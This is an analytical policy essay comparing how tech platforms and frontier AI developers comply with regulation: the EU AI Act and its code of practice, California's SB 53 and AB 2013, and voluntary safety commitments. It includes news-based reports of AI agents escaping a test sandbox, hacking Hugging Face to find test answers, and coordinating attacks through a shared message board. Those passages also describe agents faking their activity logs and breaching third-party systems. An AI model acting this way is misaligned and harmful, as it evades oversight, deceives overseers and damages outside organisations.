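The AI Act's voluntary code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had all signed by the start of August. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names Chinese AI companies as the other notable non-signatories.

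The late signatures are not evidence of deadline gaming, since companies could not have signed before the text existed. Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence of minimal compliance, because signing is optional and the Act imposes the same duties on Meta as on everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a presumption that signatories conform with the Act. Meta gave up that presumption by not signing, so it has to find another way to convince the Commission that it complies.

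A company that wanted to do as little as possible might even prefer to sign the code and then rely on its exceptions. For example, signatories must obtain independent evaluations of their models, but only as far as they can find qualified assessors. xAI's choice looks more selective than Meta's because xAI avoided the code's commitments on copyright and documentation, though the Act's duties on both subjects still apply to it.

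The Commission made its first move on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, by requesting information from more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. A request on this scale does not imply that any particular company has done something wrong.

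### The agents that escaped from tests

OpenAI and Anthropic face more pointed questions about AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software.

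The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the new questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

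*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The insufficient documents could be a sign of minimal cooperation, or the companies may not have known what a new regulator wanted. Outsiders can't tell which, because the documents are not public. Two rounds of questions within a few months are also unremarkable, since the Commission sent Apple more.

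The larger dispute is about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story, raised this doubt. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also supports the Commission, because it covers risks that may stem from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption may also fit one of OpenAI's models better than another. The company said both GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" took part in the attack. If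 GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI could hardly describe all its work on that model as pre-release research.

This disagreement resembles the one over "free of charge" in the DMA, because the text leaves room for argument. Relying on the exemption would not be enough to show that a developer was acting in bad faith, since outside lawyers share that reading. How the developer handles testing while the question is open is better evidence of its intentions. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it could put stronger security controls in place. No regulator had ordered the pause.

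### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California has had a more direct dispute about whether a developer followed its own safety framework. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

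The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). When a model reaches high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

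OpenAI replied that it did not need these safeguards. It said it reads the framework as requiring them only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had found no long-range autonomy in its tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

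OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and found them unambiguous.

Ambiguity is a weaker defence for OpenAI than it was for Apple or Meta, because OpenAI wrote the text itself. It could also have changed the text before the release, since SB 53 allows a developer to amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI instead explained the wording in a report about a single model. In its favour, it published that explanation with the release, so the argument predates the accusation.

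If OpenAI's staff had always meant the safeguards to apply only when both conditions were met, they drafted the framework badly. But if they adopted this narrower reading only after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the high level, they were probably looking for the minimum they could defend as compliance. Internal documents could show which is true, as they did in Apple's case, but none has become public.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could try to obtain them. In February his office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and it has announced no finding on the model since. At a legislative hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

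### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Bonta did announce an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the hack to the state. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". The law covers a short list of incidents, such as death, injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and excludes what happens during an evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of that summer's escapes triggered the law.

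OpenAI therefore broke no reporting duty in California, although it had tried to keep the state's rules lighter. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A year later the company lobbied against SB 53. Lobbying is lawful and is not minimal compliance. But a company that helps to defeat or weaken a rule has less to comply with later, so a clean record under the weaker rule is weak evidence of its willingness to comply.

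OpenAI published an account of the hack anyway, a few days after Hugging Face reported it in mid-July. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Silence would have been risky by then, since others might have traced the attack to OpenAI. But the company went further than it had to by giving access to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. Their findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, about 700 of them had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their activity logs.

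OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went or how effectively the company had responded. The inquiry therefore focused on what the agents did rather than what managers knew. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for setting these limits, such as pending legal claims, and no law required it to give outside investigators access.

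Public officials had trouble getting more information from OpenAI. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas asked for the agents' logs, but the company's reply of 31 August instead referred him to its blog post, a conference presentation and the outside investigations. Casar called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter that his office published. A letter from one congressman is not legally binding, so OpenAI was free to refuse. A subpoena has more legal force, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced one against the company on 24 August.

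In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Three months is much longer than the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting the incidents it covers, but those 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The Medicare delay is evidence of deadline gaming only if OpenAI knew about the breach and held back the news.

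By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is a lot of disclosure for a company with few legal duties to disclose, but much of it came months after the events. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not yet disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

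Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. When KQED covered the Hugging Face hack in July, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers had reported nothing similar. They may have had no such incidents, or they may not have disclosed them, as the law allowed. A comparison based on published incidents therefore makes the more open companies look worse.

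### The training-data law

AB 2013 is a separate California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all published disclosures that January. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found these first disclosures vague.

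Vague summaries may well be minimal compliance, since artists, publishers and researchers can learn little from them about whether a model was trained on their work. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and more detail is harder to provide. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* explains that a developer can simply acknowledge that it used a certain dataset, while finer disclosure means tracking single documents, paragraphs or even exact strings of text, which takes more computing and work. The paper adds that it is hard even to define what counts as part of the training data, which leaves room for honest ambiguity as well as malpractice.

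The same companies' European disclosures offer a way to test this. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If a developer gives Europeans much more detail than Californians about the same model, it had the information all along and gave Californians the least detail it could defend.

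xAI also challenged AB 2013 in court. It filed a complaint in a federal court in Los Angeles in 2025, before the law took effect, asking the judge to block it. An open lawsuit is different from minimal compliance, because the company says plainly that it does not accept the duty and lets a judge decide. It can still produce delay if the court suspends the law in the meantime, as European and Irish courts did with several orders under the GDPR.

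### Promises made in Seoul and Washington

The strongest evidence of AI companies missing deadlines concerns a promise they faced no penalty for breaking. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that four companies already had a framework by September 2024 and another 13 had promised one in Seoul.

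In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published the safety frameworks they had promised under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, just in time for the deadline set by the Paris summit. There is no evidence that they had finished the documents earlier and held them back. Mistral AI and some other signatories had not published a framework when the summit opened.

xAI published a draft that it expected to apply only to future models it had not yet started to develop. It promised an updated version within three months and took about six. The draft let xAI say that it had produced a framework, but placed no limits on the models it was selling or building at the time. This is minimal compliance by any reasonable reading, although with a promise and not a law. xAI was a young company with fewer staff than Google or Microsoft, which may explain the delay but does not explain why the draft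 left out its current models.

A developer can also publish its framework on time but commit to very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores measure how ambitious each framework is, so a developer could score badly and still have kept its Seoul commitments, which did not require it to match a nuclear operator.

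It is harder to find out whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says outside assessments are scarce partly because the frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standard audits. It also notes that the frameworks, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI and its critics could disagree about long-range autonomy partly because OpenAI had no definitive way to measure it.

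Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure directly whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises they made to the American government, most of them in 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. A company got a point for an indicator only if its publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met it.

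The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on that promise, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure published evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company did nothing. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Apple signed only in July 2024, about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Some of the other companies largely do not develop models, so the promise about weights was barely relevant to them.

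OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the companies that matter most here, took the six highest places, each scoring at least 60%. Their lead may be partly due to their size and having staff to write reports. Still, the study provides little evidence that frontier developers neglect their promises more than other AI companies do. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the promises themselves, which were often vague and came with no system for checking them.

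Developers can also reduce what they have to do by changing what they promised. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades leading AI companies in a regular safety index. According to KQED, the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits.

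Revising a voluntary promise is not a breach, and a developer may have learned that the old limit was in the wrong place. A revision is more suspicious when it comes shortly before the developer would have had to pause. SB 53 does little to prevent such revisions. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summarized its requirements as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". Under the DMA, gatekeepers could argue about what their duties meant but could not rewrite them.

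### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

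The request would close much of the gap that had kept the Hugging Face hack outside the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, identifies the same gap, concluding that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later rules, but the law cannot do this well if the most revealing incidents are exempt. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but its conclusion matches what state officials had already acknowledged at the hearing.

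OpenAI's motives are less clear. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller developers. OpenAI had made nearly the same point in 2025, when it warned the governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. Kimura saw no contradiction in also thinking that the protections in the rules might be necessary.

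The timing suggests another motive. OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing the hack, when several states had already demanded explanations in writing. A company in that position has reason to show that it supports regulation. It may also prefer to propose rules that resemble its current practices before lawmakers write harsher ones.

The request may still be sincere, and OpenAI would have to obey the stricter rules too. But public support is easy to give. OpenAI's response to specific wording from lawmakers will be better evidence of its intentions, because it will then have to decide whether to back outside checks and firm reporting dates that could expose its own failures.

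## Where does the comparison between platforms and AI developers break down?

OpenAI asked California for a stricter safety law, but it is hard to imagine Apple asking the Commission for stricter rules on App Store links. Platforms and AI developers differ in what they give up by complying, whom a breach hurts and who can see it. Some of these differences make minimal compliance less likely among AI developers than the platform record suggests, while others make it harder to detect or more dangerous.

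### What compliance costs

The DMA's rule on links threatens Apple's recurring commission on App Store sales. AI safety rules mainly add cost and delay. A developer has to pay people to test a model and may have to wait a few weeks to release it, but can then sell it at full price. A developer therefore has less to gain from evading a routine safety duty than Apple had from restricting links.

The difference shrinks when a developer expects a bad result. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and a full evaluation takes 30 days. Skipping the evaluation brings in about $300 million. If the evaluation would have revealed a fault that takes another 180 days to fix, skipping it brings in $2.1 billion, so the incentive to skip is strongest for the models that most need testing.

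Developers also have their own interest in avoiding disasters. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that in September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth.

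These statements may be sincere, but so far they have required little sacrifice. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the July signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. thezvi also quotes a rough count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. A developer would also bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so it has reason to test less than the public would want.

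### Competition punishes the developer that waits

The July signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a new model fully. If both do, each earns 10. If only one skips the tests, it reaches the market first and earns 14, while the other earns 5. If both skip them, neither gets ahead, accidents drive some customers away, and each earns 7. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn 7, when they could have earned 10 by testing.

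Apple faced little pressure of this kind over links, because few iPhone users would have switched to a phone maker with stricter app store terms.

Competition makes AI developers more likely to skip tests when nobody checks. But it also gives them a reason to want a rule that binds everyone, because reliable enforcement would let each earn 10. A gatekeeper has no such reason to welcome a rule that takes away its commission. OpenAI could therefore sincerely support a stricter law and still do the minimum under it if it suspected its competitors were doing the same.

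This reason for wanting a rule is weaker if the rule doesn't cover serious competitors, and American developers worry about Chinese ones. Amodei has argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also acknowledged that getting China's cooperation would be difficult.

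Investment adds to the pressure to release new models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large finds it harder to afford a month without a new model to sell.

### Harm that a fine cannot repair

Much of the harm from platform breaches builds up gradually, and some of it can be repaired. An app developer that paid too much commission can sue for the money. Other losses are permanent. The Commission's 2026 fine on Google will not bring back a price comparison service that closed in 2019. But no platform case involved anything like the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses.

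A fine cannot undo such an event, and the threat of one may not have deterred it. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds its assets, the deterrent stops growing with the harm. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to design AI systems to obey the law. The proposal's supporters expect liability after the event to be inadequate where the stakes are high and breaches are hard to detect. They would require certification before AI is used in high-risk areas, especially government, but accept that full approval may be too onerous elsewhere.

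This is a reason not to wait for harm, but regulators can still use fines. If the law requires a test and a developer skips it, a regulator can penalize the developer before anything goes wrong. Many AI incidents, such as the Medicare breach in Australia, are also limited enough for ordinary remedies to work.

### A skipped test has no daily victim

Most of the platform cases began with someone who had a grievance. Epic sued Apple, noyb brought complaints for users, and comparison services campaigned against Google's auction for years. These complainants could see much of what they objected to, because Apple published its terms and anyone could see Google's results. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes public workshops in June and July 2025 at which business users and consumer groups could comment on what six gatekeepers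 had done to comply.

A skipped safety test leaves nobody worse off until the model causes harm. A competing developer that ran the same test would have a motive to complain, but it can't tell that the test was skipped, because much of the work takes place on private computers and the public sees only the summary the developer chooses to publish.

Even a regulator with access to the facts may struggle to prove a breach. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, compared the GDPR with a draft of the AI Act. Under the GDPR, an authority need only show that a company used personal data without a valid legal ground. They thought it much less clear what would prove that a developer had done too little to reduce risk. They suggested that regulators might rely on the GDPR against AI companies, leaving the AI Act largely symbolic. The final Act and its code of practice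 give the Commission more to check than the draft did, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centred on the same difficulty.

Developers can also miss problems inside their own systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents and later a fourth. Before these searches, neither company could have given a regulator a full account, even if it had wanted to.

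Platforms also hide things. Visitors to a website cannot easily tell whether it still collects their data after they refuse, and Apple's reasons for its 27% commission became public only because a judge demanded the documents. But outsiders could see the commission itself, and that was enough to start a case.

Regulators depend more on people inside the company when no injured party is watching. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, whom they picked at random from public lists of notable cases. At least 90% were insiders, and most of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half went first to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% had turned to an outside party by their last report.

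The same cases suggest that regulators cannot count on whistleblowers to act quickly or in large numbers. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date known, it typically lasted about three years, long enough for several generations of AI models. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker also warn that their sample is small and covers only famous cases in which someone came forward. It does not show how many employees knew of a breach and kept quiet.

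AI employees may be in a weaker position than many of these whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American law generally protects public employees better than private ones, and private companies build most of the leading models. SB 53 has since added some protection in California. A manager at a smaller company may also find it easier to guess who blew the whistle. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's study had about 38,000 employees, whereas LinkedIn listed about 5,600 for Anthropic and 10,500 for OpenAI in July 2026.

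Outside evaluators can partly replace the missing complainants, because their job is to look for problems before anyone gets hurt. But they need access inside the company to do this, whereas app developers could find out what Apple charged without it. In September Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators offices, badges and ongoing access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

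### Models change faster than cases

The Commission took 13 months to decide its cases against Apple over links and Meta over pay-or-consent, and 28 months to decide the Google cases it opened on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model by that summer. If the Commission had opened a case about GPT-5.3-Codex on its release and worked as fast as it did on the Apple case, it would have finished in March 2027.

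GDPR cases could take even longer. noyb has complained that OpenAI's ChatGPT produces false statements about people. In *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned that this complaint could take ten years if it followed the same course as a 2013 complaint about Facebook's data transfers.

Apple's App Store was much the same business at the end of its DMA case as at the start, so a late order could still help app developers. AI changes more in that time. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. An order about one model may arrive after its developer has replaced it, so an AI developer can benefit from slow enforcement without doing anything to cause the delay.

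Frequent releases also help regulators. A developer usually applies the same safety framework to several models, so a ruling on what the framework's wording requires remains useful after the model in dispute is gone. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new model, which gives California more chances to compare a developer's words with its conduct than the Commission gets from the DMA's yearly reports.

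### Governments that need the companies

Governments use frontier models for defence and intelligence. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, to carry out offensive cyber operations. The economy also depends on these companies. According to Axios, about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A government that depends on AI developers in these ways may hesitate to stop a model from going on sale.

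The US government still has power over the AI developers it depends on. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Earlier, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

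In the Pentagon case, the government punished a developer for keeping a restriction rather than evading one. A government that is also a customer may want fewer limits than its own safety officials do. The Commission faces less of this conflict because it is not a major military customer, but it has to consider that developers may withhold products from Europe or Washington may retaliate over trade.

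### A record made up mostly of disputes

The best-documented platform cases are contested ones, because quiet compliance rarely leads to a court ruling or news coverage. By April 2026, the Commission had opened seven non-compliance investigations under the DMA, all into Alphabet, Apple or Meta and none into Amazon, Booking, ByteDance or Microsoft.

Other changes attracted much less attention. The European Commission mentions in its annual report that in 2025 Microsoft made it easier to set a default browser. Alphabet let users schedule daily, weekly or monthly transfers of their data to other services, and it worked with Apple on a way to move data between Android phones and iPhones. Microsoft and Alphabet also introduced screens that ask users for consent before combining their data. A significant percentage of users refused, so the screens evidently gave them a usable way to do so.

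But the absence of an investigation does not prove that a company complied. The Commission prefers to settle problems through regulatory dialogue. In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that wants tougher enforcement, calls this a losing strategy when some of the largest companies "actively sabotage the law".

A company can also escape a duty without a dispute. On 5 March 2024, two days before the DMA's compliance deadline, Meta asked the Commission to release its Marketplace service from the law because Meta had removed the service's business users. The Commission agreed in April 2025. Meta's move was lawful, but it is close to what McBarnet called creative compliance, and a list of fines would not include it.

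Some of the platform evidence does not depend on disputes. Nouwens and colleagues checked websites' consent banners whether or not anyone had complained, and still found that few met the legal minimum, so selection bias cannot explain the whole pattern. Because of that bias, though, the famous cases are better evidence of how companies behave when a duty is expensive and open to argument than of how often they behave that way. Nobody can use them to estimate what share of AI developers will comply badly.

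| Lesson from platforms | Does it transfer to AI developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vague duties help a company defend the least it can do | Fully | Duties to reduce risk are at least as open to argument |
| Internal documents are the best evidence of intent | Fully | Outsiders see even less of a developer's reasoning |
| Regulators that rely on company reports can miss failures for months | Fully | Developers have missed failures in their own tests |
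| Companies resist most where compliance costs most | Partly | The cost is usually delay, and it depends on what competitors do |
| A fine deters if the company expects it to exceed the gain | Partly | It can deter a skipped test but cannot repair a catastrophe |
| Rivals and customers bring breaches to light | Not at all for unpublished safety work | They cannot see it |
| A late order still does some good | Partly | The model may be gone, but a ruling on the framework still applies |
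| The share of platforms that complied badly | Not at all | Disputed cases do not give a reliable share even for platforms |

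## How should deadlines and duties be written?

The DMA gave gatekeepers the same six months for duties that needed very different amounts of work. Apple could allow links to outside offers by changing its contracts, but opening iPhone notifications to other companies' watches meant rewriting software. Feasey and colleagues concluded that "setting arbitrary deadlines is not likely to be helpful", because a reasonable deadline depends on the duty and the company's business model.

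This is a good argument against setting one deadline for everything, but a weaker one against setting deadlines at all. Apple and Meta both acted when the Commission's 60-day deadlines ran out in 2025 and daily penalties became possible. Those deadlines came with a specific order and a consequence, which the March 2024 deadline mostly lacked.

### Four kinds of deadline

| Kind of deadline | Example | Gaming it stops | Gaming it invites |
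|---|---|---|---|
| Single calendar date | The DMA's 7 March 2024 | Open-ended delay, because everyone knows when a breach begins | Acting on the last day, revealing terms too late, lobbying to move the date |
| Staged milestones | Apple's dates for opening iPhone notifications | Keeping the work hidden until the end | Token early stages, requests for more time |
| Duty triggered by an event | The AI Act's notice about a large training run | Releasing new models while a distant date approaches | Redefining the event, staying just under a threshold |
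| Bar on release until the company shows compliance | The AI Act's checks on some high-risk systems | Earning money from delay | Thin evidence, pressure on whoever checks it, riskier use before release |

The imaginary marketplace finished its export tool in the second month but withheld it until the sixth. A milestone requiring a test version in the third month would have let sellers try the tool and dispute the fee. The marketplace could still have offered a test version that exported only ten records, so a milestone has to state what the early version must be able to do.

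Deadlines triggered by events suit AI because they keep pace with releases. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate the number of operations before starting pre-training, which builds a model's general abilities. The notice can therefore arrive months before release.

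But the provider makes that estimate itself, and the guidelines accept a 30% margin of error. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, could in good faith have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. A provider that distills a smaller model from a larger "parent" model also does not have to count the computing that trained the parent. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it first has to learn how capable the model is.

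Barring a model's release until the company complies changes the incentive most. A company that loses $10 million for each day a model stays off the market has no reason to delay compliance. But it loses the same amount when the regulator is slow, so it has reason to press for quick approval or a weaker test. A bar on release also doesn't cover what happens before release. It would not have stopped the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face hack unless it had also covered dangerous testing.

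### The later date for older models

A transition period gives extra time to companies that were already in the market when a rule began. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore got two more years than one that released a model a day later.

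Some extra time for older models is fair, because developers trained them before they knew the details of their duties and may no longer have full records of the training data. But a developer with a nearly finished model had an incentive to release it in July 2025, whether or not it had been tested.

A developer can also gain by calling a new model an update. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the same provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and they apply the 2027 date to that whole lifecycle. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) says this supports the argument that a provider can keep modifying an old model without losing the later date. Only a new large pre-training run would clearly end the provider's claim to that date.

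The law firm also points out that the Commission considered a stricter test in its working documents, under which a change that used more than a third of the original training computing would have produced a distinct model. The final guidelines apply that test only to companies that modify someone else's model. Even the stricter version might have missed a lot. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes cases in which fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, quickly changed what a model could do using far less than a third of the original computing.

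None of this shows that any developer has used the later date this way. The benefit also shrinks with time, since a developer that avoids new pre-training runs will probably fall behind its competitors. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so relying on them carries some risk.

The broad definition of a model also has an advantage, because once the duties apply, the provider must keep assessing risks through every later update. The mistake was to use the same definition for the exemption. A safer clause would end the extra time on a fixed date or when the model becomes significantly more capable, whichever comes first.

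### How the high-risk deadline moved

Companies can also try to get deadlines postponed. In 2025 about 50 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act after the code of practice missed its May deadline. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reports that the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, more than 40 other experts and 52 civil society groups urged the Commission to refuse. The Commission kept the August 2025 date for general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the code within weeks.

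The companies had more success with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. These cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final version of the AI amendments.

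| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had wanted to tie the rules' start to the availability of technical standards, with these dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*. Fixed dates were probably the better choice, because under the Commission's version companies would have known only that the rules would begin some time before December 2027, and anyone able to delay the standards would have had a reason to do so.

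The official reason for the delay was real. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the two European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards. The Act let the Commission write substitute specifications, but these were also late, as were many national authorities.

CFG concludes that the Commission "ultimately sided with industry". Missing standards and lobbying can both explain the outcome, because the public bodies' failures let companies ask for more time without opposing the rules. To prevent this, lawmakers could set the start date only after the standards exist, or state in advance which basic duties apply if the standards are late.

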